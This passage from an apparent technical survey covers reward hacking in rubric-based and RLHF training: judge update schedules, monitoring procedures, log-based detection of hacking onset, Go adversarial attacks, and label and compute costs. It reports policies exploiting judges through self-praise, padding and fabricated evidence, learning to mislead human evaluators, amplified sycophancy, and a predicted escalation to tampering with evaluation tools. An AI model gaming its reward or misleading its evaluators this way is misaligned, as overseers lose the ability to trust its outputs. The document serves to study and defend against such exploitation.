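The last term comes from the writer trying out different rubrics. For example, suppose p is 0.8 under every rubric and both directions have length 1. The grader's variance is then 0.16, and the writer's is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, five times as large. Xu and colleagues therefore train the grader first, on fixed rubrics, so that the writer later learns from a more reliable grader. This supports that order, but the comparison is between the grader's turns and the writer's, and doesn't cover simultaneous updates.

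Their ablation likewise tests only the order of training. Training the grader first gave an average accuracy of 74.8 across ten tests of judging, compared with 72.4 for training the writer first. Most of that difference comes from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy was 41.9 with the grader trained first and 24.4 with the writer trained first. Across the other nine tests, the averages differ by only 0.8 points, and training the writer first did better on four. Accuracy on the instruction-following test also fell to 25.6 when Xu and colleagues removed the format reward, so the test seems unusually sensitive to changes in training. The evidence for training the grader first is therefore fairly weak.

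The two models in Rubric-ARM, a rubric writer and a grader, together form the judge, and Xu and colleagues finished training them before using them to train a policy. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained against this judge with GRPO averaged 55.4 on tests of instruction following and everyday requests, compared with 52.3 with another judge and 46.8 before training. But the experiment doesn't show how to schedule updates between a judge and a policy. The rubric writer and grader are trained toward the same goal, so nothing pushes them to circle like the players in the xy game, whose goals are opposed.

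*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong et al., 2026) adapted the method to score one response at a time. The grader answers true or false for each criterion, and the score is the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". A confident pass (0.9 against 0.1) scores 0.8 and a doubtful one (0.55 against 0.45) scores 0.1, whereas a plain pass mark would treat them as equal. On one benchmark, this scoring resolved 98 of 140 ties correctly and preserved 305 of 312 choices that were already correct.

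Rubric-ARROW's average accuracy was 73.1 after three alternating rounds, compared with 69.3 after the supervised warm-up alone. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare schedules. They prove that while one model is frozen, the other approaches a stationary point, where further small updates bring no improvement. The proof doesn't cover the whole sequence of turns, which can fail even if each turn succeeds.

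### How often to update the judge

For example, suppose each player in the xy game with the pull now trains until it stops improving before the other has a turn. The policy's best response is x = 10y and the judge's is y = −10x. Starting from y = 1, x goes to 10, y to −100 and x to −1,000. Every turn converges, but the players keep moving further apart.

Shorter turns prevent this. With 10 steps per turn, the distance shrinks by about 10 per cent per round on average, but with 40 it eventually grows more than ninefold per round. The limit for this game is 19 steps, which depends on the step size and the strength of the pull.

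For real models, the speed at which reward hacking spreads gives a rough upper limit on the interval between judge updates. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a judge and watched policies exploit them. In five of the six runs where a policy exploited a fault, use of the exploit rose by at least 40 per cent in the 100 steps after it took hold. If the judge is updated only every few hundred steps, most of the rise could therefore happen between updates.

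Updating too often is also a problem, because each update uses fewer examples and is therefore noisier, and the policy has less time to learn from one consistent set of scores. The methods in earlier sections range from an update at every policy step to one every 6,000 steps, but they also differ in their models, labels and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which interval is best. A developer could start with a small judge update every 10 to 20 policy steps. If outside evaluators find more errors just before each update than just after, the interval is probably too long. If the judge's accuracy on fresh outputs swings from one update to the next, each update probably needs more examples or a lower learning rate.

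### Keeping old data and old versions

A judge that trains only on the newest outputs can stop detecting old tricks, as happened when RARO was run without saved answers. To counter this, *replay* mixes saved outputs into each new batch. Sampling evenly from everything saved would make the judge adapt more and more slowly, because the newest outputs would make up half the batch in round 2 but only a tenth in round 10. Reserving a fixed share of each batch for new outputs avoids this. The developer can fill the rest with a few examples of every known exploit and a broader sample of ordinary responses.

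Developers also need saved versions of both models, because continuing from a collapsed policy often fails, as the results on refreshing showed. Restoring both models and changing nothing else would probably lead to the same exploit. It is better to restore the policy from before the decline, label some outputs from the failed stretch, and add them to the judge's training data before continuing.

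### Reading the scores of a changing judge

A rising score shows that the policy is improving by a constant standard only if the judge is fixed, because scores from different versions of a judge aren't directly comparable. Retraining a reward model can shift every score by a constant without affecting the Bradley-Terry loss, or stretch the scale if the new model is more confident. Changing a rubric can also change the reward for the same response, as happened to report A in the earlier example.

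To put the scores on a common scale, a developer can rescore a fixed set of outputs after every update. These numbers are made up for illustration:

| | Judge version 1 | Judge version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the fixed set | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation of the fixed set | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean score of the policy's current outputs | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Policy's lead, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.5 |

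The policy's raw score doubled, but its lead over the fixed set halved. This could be because the policy got worse or because the new judge has stopped rewarding a trick, so the developer still needs evidence from outside the training loop.

A full monitoring procedure could look like this:

1. Before training, set aside a fixed set of outputs of varied quality, some prompts, some human labels, and one or more evaluators from other model families. None of these may enter training or help to choose the judge's updates.
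2. After each judge update, rescore the fixed set. Record the mean, the spread and how often the judge agrees with the human labels.
3. Every 20 to 25 policy steps, have the policy answer the reserved prompts. Score the answers with both the current judge and the outside evaluators.
4. At longer intervals, have people compare pairs of these fresh answers, and measure how often the judge picks the same one.
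5. Stop according to a rule written down before training began.

Step 4 is necessary because a judge's accuracy on a fixed test can stay high while the policy exploits the judge, as happened with the frozen judge in the Cooper experiments. With 200 pairs and 80 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is between 5 and 6 points either way, so a sample that small reveals only large changes.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a version of step 3. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers. The study tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. It also tracks the training reward, to check that a remedy isn't just slowing training down. If either judge is too generous by a constant amount, its curve shifts but keeps its shape, so the warning sign is a widening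 gap. The gap can't reveal a bias that both judges share, so the procedure also needs human labels.

Each judge needs its own alarm threshold, because one may score mostly at the top of the scale and another in the middle. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the threshold for each judge and task at the score that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest responses in held-out data. A clean batch of 512 responses would then produce about 26 false alarms, so a single flag is weak evidence of reward hacking, but 60 flags in a batch would be well beyond chance.

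A developer could stop training once the outside score has gone 100 steps without a new best, then restore the best checkpoint. The final measurement should use prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, to avoid exaggerating the peak score.

### Scoring errors and gaps in the rubric

When outside evaluators disagree with the training judge, the cause may be the judge's grading or the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared each judge's grades on individual criteria with the majority grade from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training. The weak judge agreed with the majority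 83 per cent of the time in medicine and 76 per cent in science, and the strong judge 92 per cent in both.

To find scoring errors, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel the same responses and rubrics as the training judge. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the last check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, so the measure is conservative.

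| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the score the weak judge gave the policy kept rising. The 100-step stopping rule would have ended this run by step 300. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

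The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion (36 per cent of cases), gave credit for something the response implied but never stated (35 per cent), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29 per cent). Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent some errors of the first kind.

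To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's responses with the original policy's, both with and without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

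Better grading can't close this gap, because the rubrics mostly reward a response for including particular content. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, and the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. HealthBench gives most of its weight to inclusion too, which may be why the policy's score on it kept improving. An outside benchmark can have the same gap as the training rubric, so a developer should include some comparisons that use no rubric.

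These results depend on model judges, whose preferences without a rubric may also differ from people's. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. But the disagreement between the two kinds of comparison is large and appeared in all four main runs.

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before reinforcement learning begins, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects at that stage. *Rubric Dropout* works during training, leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the rubric varies. This makes any single criterion harder to exploit, but it doesn't add criteria that were missing from the original rubric.

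#### A stopping signal without outside judges

Running three large models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only the policy. The policy answers each prompt with the rubric in view. The developer then calculates how likely the policy would have been to write the same answer without seeing the rubric:

gap = average per token of [ln π(y | prompt) − ln π(y | prompt and rubric)]

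If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2. A gap near zero means the policy already writes roughly what it would write if it were given the rubric.

In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its peak fell within 100 steps of the panel's. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end, so it never gave a signal to stop. The measure is useful as a warning that takes little compute, but an error of 100 steps matters when quality peaks at step 200. The panel's score also came from the rubric, so the measure hasn't been shown to detect anything the rubric leaves out.

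### Finding the start of hacking in the logs

Mahmoud and colleagues had to estimate when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a testbed, CHERRL, in which the reward's flaw is known in advance. The reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a set format. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, using one feature per run, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

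They placed the start of hacking at the first step where both the average gap between the total reward and the ordinary score and the share of top-scoring outputs containing the shortcut were high. A gap of 0.1 means that a fifth of the outputs are earning the bonus. Using both signals avoids flagging a phrase that appears often but earns nothing. They smoothed both signals over five steps, tried 12 combinations of thresholds, and took the most common starting step.

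Hacking started as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It generally started sooner when the exploited feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. Self-praise was less common in good answers at first and took more than 450 steps to emerge in both tasks. A run can therefore show no hacking for several hundred steps and still develop it later.

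In ordinary training, nobody has the separate bonus score. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a language-model agent could find the starting point from logs containing only the step, prompt, output, total score and rubric. The agent compares early and late outputs, guesses the shortcut, counts how often it appears at several steps, then searches more closely where the count begins to rise.

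| Method | Total error over detected runs | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, best version | 120 steps | 0 of 6 |
| General coding agents | 198 to 420 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor, without scores | 217 steps | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor, with scores | 300 steps | 3 of 6 |

The fixed monitors read three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. A reassuring closing line looks harmless in one answer, and the problem is clear only from how much more common such lines have become. The agent had an average error of 20 steps and cost about five US cents per run.

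The agent worked on complete logs after training, so these results don't show how early it could detect hacking in a live run. Because all six runs contained hacking, the comparison gives no false-alarm rate. The planted shortcuts also left visible traces in the wording or layout, while a subtly misleading argument would be harder to count.

A person can follow the same method by hand. Looking only at the latest outputs may reveal the shortcut but not when it began. In one exploratory run, an agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and placed the start at step 631 instead of around step 116. A convincing diagnosis needs examples from before, during and after the rise.

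CHERRL also shows why outside evaluators should test the task the policy was trained on. After instruction-following training with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 after the same training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model as judge, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5, so a developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have chosen the policy that had learned to praise itself.

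### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Several of these symptoms can have more than one cause, so it is worth reading a sample of outputs before changing anything.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score rises while outside evaluators' scores level off or fall | The policy is exploiting scoring errors | Restore the policy from before the split; retrain the judge on labelled outputs from the failed stretch, or use a stronger judge |
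| Outside judges prefer the trained policy with the rubric but not without it | The rubric omits important faults | Add criteria for errors, padding and irrelevance; reduce the weight on inclusion |
| The raw score jumps immediately after a judge update | The judge's scale has changed | Rescore the fixed set and compare the policy's lead over it |
| The judge is accurate on the fixed test but not on fresh outputs | The policy now writes unlike the test examples | Label fresh outputs and retrain the judge |
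| A habit disappears and later returns | The judge has lost its ability to detect an old trick | Replay saved examples of known exploits |
| The policy's and judge's rewards swing back and forth | Updates are too large or turns too long | Take smaller steps and shorter turns; strengthen the penalties on movement |
| Nearly every response shares a phrase, topic or layout | The policy has lost its variety | Restore an earlier policy; have labellers compare new responses with older ones |
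| All responses to a prompt get almost the same score | The criteria are too general or the judge is too lenient | Use more specific criteria or finer grades |
| The judge and outside evaluators agree, but people don't | The models share a bias | Collect more human labels; replace the evaluators |

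## Whether exploitation is stopped or only postponed

If updating the reward model prevents the decline in quality, a developer can train for as long as the policy keeps improving, but if it only delays the decline, the developer still needs a rule for when to stop. Wolf and colleagues found some overoptimisation after four rounds of updates, but four rounds are too few to tell whether more would have removed it.

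### Three meanings of "stop"

When someone says that a method stops reward hacking, they could be making any of these claims, which predict different things about a long run:

| Claim | True quality | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| The peak disappears | Rises, levels off and stays level however long training continues | No bad habit keeps spreading |
| The peak moves | Rises for longer than with a fixed judge, then falls | The fall starts at a higher KL divergence |
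| One exploit replaces another | May rise, stay level or fall | One bad habit becomes rarer while another spreads |

Exploits can replace one another whether or not average quality peaks. If each new exploit does about as much harm as the last, average quality stays level and the run looks stable, so a developer has to count particular habits as well as track the average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests the removal of one exploit in methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

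To tell whether training the reward model alongside the policy prevents a decline in quality or only delays it, a developer has to keep training well past the point where quality declined with a fixed judge, and measure quality with evaluators that aren't used in training. No run can prove that quality will never decline, but a longer run without a decline shows that any decline would have to start later.

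A separate test is to freeze the final judge and train a new policy against it. This shows whether the judge has become robust or whether only the continual updates kept the policy from exploiting it.

### How a better judge moves the peak

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), shows how easily a delayed peak can be mistaken for a solution. Quality peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, with a gain of βd. The table compares the earlier example (α = 1, β = 0.4) with a judge for which β = 0.3.

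| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 20 nats | 106 nats |
| Gain in true quality at the peak | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Gain at 106 nats | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| KL divergence where the gain returns to zero | 148 nats | 786 nats |

With β = 0.3, quality would rise throughout a run that ended at 100 nats. But the formula still has a peak beyond that point, which disappears only if β reaches zero.

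Keeping α fixed and lowering β is a reasonable way to represent a better judge. When Gao and colleagues enlarged their reward model, β fell smoothly and they could treat α as constant. However, they fitted the curve to judges that stayed fixed throughout training. Applying it to a changing judge is an assumption. Each update gives the policy a new function to optimise, so a single pair of α and β values may not describe the whole run.

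Gao and colleagues extend the formula to repeated refreshing by making two assumptions: α and β are the same in every round, and the distances d covered in each round add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

This makes both the distance to the peak and the gain there k times as large. With β = 0.4, four rounds would put the peak at about 320 nats, with a gain of 7.2. The formula therefore predicts that any fixed number of rounds only postpones exploitation.

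If the developer instead refreshes the judge every 2 units of distance for as long as training lasts, the same formula predicts that each round adds 2(1 − 0.4 ln 2) = 1.45 to quality, which never peaks and declines. This result depends on the refreshes continuing at short enough intervals.

This endless improvement comes from assuming that every round offers as much to gain as the first. The gains shrank in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, which is evidence against that assumption, and Gao and colleagues themselves expect the formula to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. They also note that refreshing doesn't change the losses included in α, such as those from ordinary noise.

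### The case for stopping

The best argument that updating the reward model can end exploitation assumes that the labels are accurate, arrive as fast as the policy changes and cover what it produces. Under those conditions, as the policy produces more of the overrated responses, more of them get labelled, and the reward model learns to score them lower.

Suppose an exploit starts in 1 response out of 10,000, its odds grow tenfold between refreshes, and people label 1,000 responses at each refresh. On average, the labelled responses would include 0.1 examples of the exploit at the first refresh, 1 at the second and 10 at the third. By the third, the judge may have enough examples to learn from, and the exploit still affects only 1 per cent of responses. Without a correction, it would reach half of them after two more intervals.

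The judge's errors affect training only through responses that the policy samples, so the judge doesn't have to be right about every possible text, which no set of labels could achieve. If the policy stops changing much, the judge needs to be accurate only on what the policy writes and on the small variations it tries. The judge could still misjudge many other responses without harm, because the policy would never produce them.

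Co-training prevented a collapse in the Cooper experiment, which fits this argument. But the policy and the reward model both learned from known answers, which is close to the ideal case where accurate labels always keep up with the policy.

### The case for postponement

In open-ended work, labels are limited. Aouad and colleagues prove that this caps the improvement a policy can make. M comparisons can include at most 2M different responses, and in their model the labels reveal nothing about any others. The best a policy can do is choose the best of the labelled responses that suit the prompt. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt, then

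average gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

With p = 0.01, the limit is 3.26σ for 10,000 comparisons and 3.46σ for 20,000. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore raises the limit by about 6 per cent.

This supports only part of the case for postponement. A limit on the gain doesn't imply a later decline, since quality could rise to the limit and stay there. Real reward models also learn something about responses that nobody labelled. The proof doesn't cover pairs chosen during training, as in a refresh.

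Reusing old labels may not make up for having too few. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on the same data four times instead of once, the gold score after optimisation didn't change. Training once on four times as much data gave a substantially better result.

Sampling can also miss exploits that stay rare. If 1 medical answer in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose, a batch of 1,000 labels has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such answer. A 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 labels. Average quality would barely change, so the quality curve wouldn't reveal the problem either. An exploit can also be limited to one subject, as when the policy invents cases in legal answers. Many such exploits could each be rare but add up to a common problem.

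The judge's ability sets another limit. A judge may learn to penalise padding but be unable to tell a valid argument from a fabricated one, and penalising padding would then push the policy towards fabrication. In their survey, Wang and colleagues expect policies to progress in this way as they become more capable, from exploiting surface features such as length and flattery, to fabricating reasoning and manipulating the judge's biases, and finally to tampering with the tests or tools used for evaluation. If they are right, each new exploit could be harder for people to notice than the last.

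Most experiments end too early to show whether updating the reward model prevents a decline in the policy's quality or only delays it. Adv-RM maintained the policy's quality for longer, and J-Zero's updated judge avoided an early plateau, but neither result shows what would happen in a much longer run.

A short run can even be misleading, because weak optimisation can reduce a behaviour that stronger optimisation increases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this mathematically. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting policy agrees half the time. Every response that corrects the user scores 1. Of those that agree, 99 per cent score 0 and 1 per cent score 5. Agreeing scores only 0.05 on average, so weak optimisation makes it less common. Stronger optimisation makes it more common because it increasingly favours the few responses that score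 5.

Under a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy weights each response by e^(score/τ). With τ = 1, the share of responses that agree with a false belief falls from 50 to 48 per cent. With τ = 0.5, the rare high scores dominate and the share rises to 97 per cent. A developer who tested only τ = 1 would conclude that the judge discourages such agreement.

### Repeated repair in Go

Researchers have tested this more directly on programs that play Go. They repaired a program over many rounds and then trained a new attacker against the final version.

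KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker plays badly by ordinary standards and loses to amateurs, but it exploits KataGo's misjudgement of stones arranged in a ring. KataGo's training run then began to include such positions in 0.08 per cent of its practice games. This protected KataGo from the original attacker, but the attacker won again after further training. Each gain in win rate took more computation than it had against the undefended program, so the researchers thought that much more defensive training might eventually make attacks require too much computation to be practical.

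Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran nine rounds of defence and attack. In each round, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. They then tested it against two attackers that it had not seen:

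| Attacker | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last attacker in the series, trained further against the final KataGo | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| New attacker, trained separately | 512 visits | 81% |
| New attacker, trained separately | 4,096 visits | 4% |

A visit is one step in KataGo's search for a move, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. The new attacker used less than 5 per cent of the computing power that went into training the final KataGo. The defence therefore helped, especially when KataGo searched deeply, but nine rounds did not make KataGo secure.

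Both attackers still relied on rings of stones. They varied the ring's size and surroundings in ways that hardly matter to a human player, but KataGo's defence did not generalise to these changes. In a separate test, an attacker beat another defended version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that made it give away two stones. A judge could fail similarly if it learned to penalise replies that open with "Okay" but then overrated some other stock opening.

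Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy case for the defender. KataGo is already superhuman, the attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and the rules determine who won, so every game can be labeled accurately and automatically. The defender's failure under these conditions is evidence that exploitation is only postponed.

Some of the differences between Go and language-model training favour the latter. A Go attacker gains only when KataGo loses, whereas much of what raises the judge's score also improves the response. The policy also starts from sensible writing, and a KL penalty can keep it close to that starting point. KataGo stayed frozen while each attacker trained, but a co-evolving judge changes during the attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender alongside its attackers as a possible solution.

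KataGo also had to withstand any attacker someone might train, whereas a judge used in a single run has to withstand only one policy. The judge loses that advantage if the developer freezes its final version and reuses it. In the EvoRS roleplay experiment, for example, the final reward system worked less well on a new policy than the changing system had on the original one.

### When the labels are wrong

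In Go, a defender always learns who really won. People who label essays or advice can be mistaken, and refreshing cannot correct mistakes that they keep making. The judge's error has two parts:

judge's score − true quality = (judge's score − labellers' view) + (labellers' view − true quality)

New labels reduce the first part but leave the second unchanged.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) measured the second part on two tasks with known answers. They used ordinary RLHF methods to train 7-billion-parameter policies to either answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, or write a program. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar answers and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward was passing two simple tests, which imitated how people checked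 the programs. They then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate before and after training | Rise in wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
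| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

People approved more of the outputs, even though the policies hardly became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8 for the general reward model. The trained policies defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

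The time limits probably made the errors harder to catch, and the policies were small by current standards. But time pressure on the original labellers can't fully explain the result, because the specific reward model learned from people who judged without a time limit, and the policy trained against it still became better at misleading evaluators.

#### Why retraining repeats the mistake

Wen and colleagues didn't refresh their reward models, but an example shows what could have happened if they had. Suppose annotators compare a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one and prefer the wrong one 60 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices will score the wrong answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher. Going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons reduces the margin of error on the 60 per cent from about 10 percentage points to 1, so the reward model learns the annotators'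 mistake more precisely.

If the policy initially gives each answer half the time and each round of training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, the wrong answer makes up 88 per cent of its outputs after five rounds. The judge agrees perfectly with the annotators throughout, so comparing its choices with theirs does not reveal the problem. Human labels drive the loop here, whereas in the earlier example about compliments they broke it because people preferred the useful warning. The outcome could be worse in practice, because the policy may also learn to make its wrong answers more persuasive.

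Shapira and colleagues analyse how this happens with sycophancy. When labellers favour agreement over correctness, the reward model can learn to score agreement higher, and optimisation then makes agreement more common. Rewards that favoured agreement were common in their experiments and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They derive the smallest correction to the reward that prevents sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty for agreement. This correction can help only with a bias the developer has already identified.

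*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48 per cent increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the policy also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements).

#### Which errors more labels can fix

Mistakes that consistently favour the same kind of response are a bigger problem than random ones, which tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' choices in the same direction, but they have not measured the effect. Their distinction between random and consistent mistakes applies to any shared bias, including a preference for confident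 answers.

Some biases in a judge do not come from its labellers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models and other automated judges with people on pairs of responses constructed to isolate features such as length and flattery. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. More human labels on such pairs should help, because people favoured these features less than the models did.

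Choosing difficult examples can make labeller error more damaging. Adversarial retraining and uncertainty-based selection both give labellers responses that are hard to judge. *RLTHF* (2025), which also prioritises hard cases for human labelling, warns that incorrect labels on them are more likely to carry over into later rounds. Its experiments trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed the 20 to 25 per cent that conflicted with the model's predictions. Policies trained on the altered labels improved more. This can correct inconsistent labels, but if most annotators make the same mistake, the reward model will learn it and may reverse the few labels that were right.

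The remedy therefore depends on the kind of error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data repeatedly when outputs are unlike the judge's training data, and using fact-checking, expert labels and access to sources when annotators prefer fluent but wrong answers. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how individual labels affect a reward model, and reports that this can detect annotators' biases and guide non-experts towards expert judgments. A developer could use such a method to decide which labels an expert should check before the next refresh.

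## What the methods cost in labels, compute and time

Updating a judge requires new labels, judge training, extra generation and scoring, and time spent waiting for the labels. Labels and compute cost about the same when people can label a pair in a few minutes. Experts can correct mistakes that ordinary annotators keep making, but a single expert comparison can take an hour, and labels can then cost 200 times as much as compute.

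### Formulas for the four costs

Suppose a developer runs k rounds and buys labels for n pairs in each. If m people read each pair, a reading takes h hours and an hour costs w, then

labels = k · n · m · h · w

The cost of training the judge is

judge training = c · E · N

where c is the cost of training on one pair once, E is the number of passes through the data in each round, and N is the number of pairs in one pass, added up over all the rounds. If the judge trains only on the newest pairs, N = kn. If the developer keeps every pair, N = n(1 + 2 + … + k) = nk(k + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

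Extra generation and scoring covers everything else that the computers do:

(extra responses × cost of each) + (extra judgments × cost of each) + (extra policy runs × cost of each)

A refresh that restarts the policy each time needs k policy runs instead of one.

Finally, with a annotators who each work t hours a week,

waiting = k · n · m · h / (a · t) weeks

The policy can keep training while people label its outputs, which shortens the wait, but the labeled outputs then come from a slightly older policy. Ordinary RLHF already includes one round of labeling, so refreshing the reward model over k rounds adds k − 1 rounds.

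### The compute cost of a refresh

Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 labels per round for four rounds. The table extends their settings to longer runs.

| Rounds | Labels | Pairs per pass, newest only | Pairs per pass, all kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 36,000 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 136,000 |

They made five passes in each round, so keeping everything meant 50,000 training examples in total instead of 20,000.

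Training on an old label costs far less than buying a new one. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour. That is about $0.0002 per example (the paper gives $0.00001, which doesn't match its own figures). The paper puts a human label at $0.50 to $1, thousands of times more. Its fine-tuning method updates only a small set of added parameters, so full training would cost more, but still far less than a new label.

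Training the policy takes more compute than training the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues needed 32 A100 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 192 to train a policy of the same size, a total of 224 for ordinary RLHF. Suppose each round of a refresh added as many pairs as they started with, and the reward model trained on all the pairs so far. Four rounds with restarts would take 4 × 192 = 768 GPU-hours for the policy and (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 32 = 320 for the reward model. The total of 1,088 is 4.9 times the ordinary amount, or about $2,200 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The reward model would need as many total hours as the policy only at 11 rounds, and Wolf and colleagues saw little further gain after the third.

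The four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100. Measurement, which meant scoring the policy's outputs with the gold model every 300 steps, took another 18 hours.

The periodic refresh that Asghari and colleagues tested retrains the reward model and the policy on all the data collected so far, so eight rounds require 36 rounds' worth of updates to each. Their continual algorithm generates 32 responses per label, compared with 4 in offline training. But it needed about a tenth as many labels, so the totals are similar, at 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels and 800,000 for 200,000 labels offline. The networks that measure uncertainty add less than 5 per cent to the reward model's parameters.

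### What Adv-RM's factor of three includes

Adv-RM takes about three times the compute of ordinary RLHF and needs no new human labels. Bukharin and colleagues give the time for each kind of run and the overall total, which the following breakdown reproduces:

| Stage | A100-hours |
|---|---|
| Train the first reward model | 32 |
| Search for outputs that fool it, twice | 384 |
| Retrain the reward model, twice | 64 |
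| Train the final policy | 192 |
| Total | 672 |

The searches account for most of the extra 448 hours because each search is a reinforcement learning run as long as the policy's training run. On the same machines, the whole process takes 48 hours instead of 16.

The total seems to omit the second reward model, R₂, which would add 32 hours if the developer had to train it. It also assumes one search per round. Bukharin and colleagues tuned the weight λ over three values, and running a full search for each value in both rounds would take another 768 hours, for 6.4 times the ordinary compute.

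The factor of three depends on how long the policy run is relative to the searches. If the policy run were ten times as long and the searches stayed the same length, the overhead would fall to about 23 per cent. But a longer run might need a more robust judge, and so more searching.

At $2 an hour, the extra 448 hours cost about $900. The same amount would pay for more than a thousand quick human labels but only about eight hours of an expert's time. Adv-RM therefore saves a great deal of money if the labels require an expert, but little if they are cheap.

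### Extra models and calls in co-evolution

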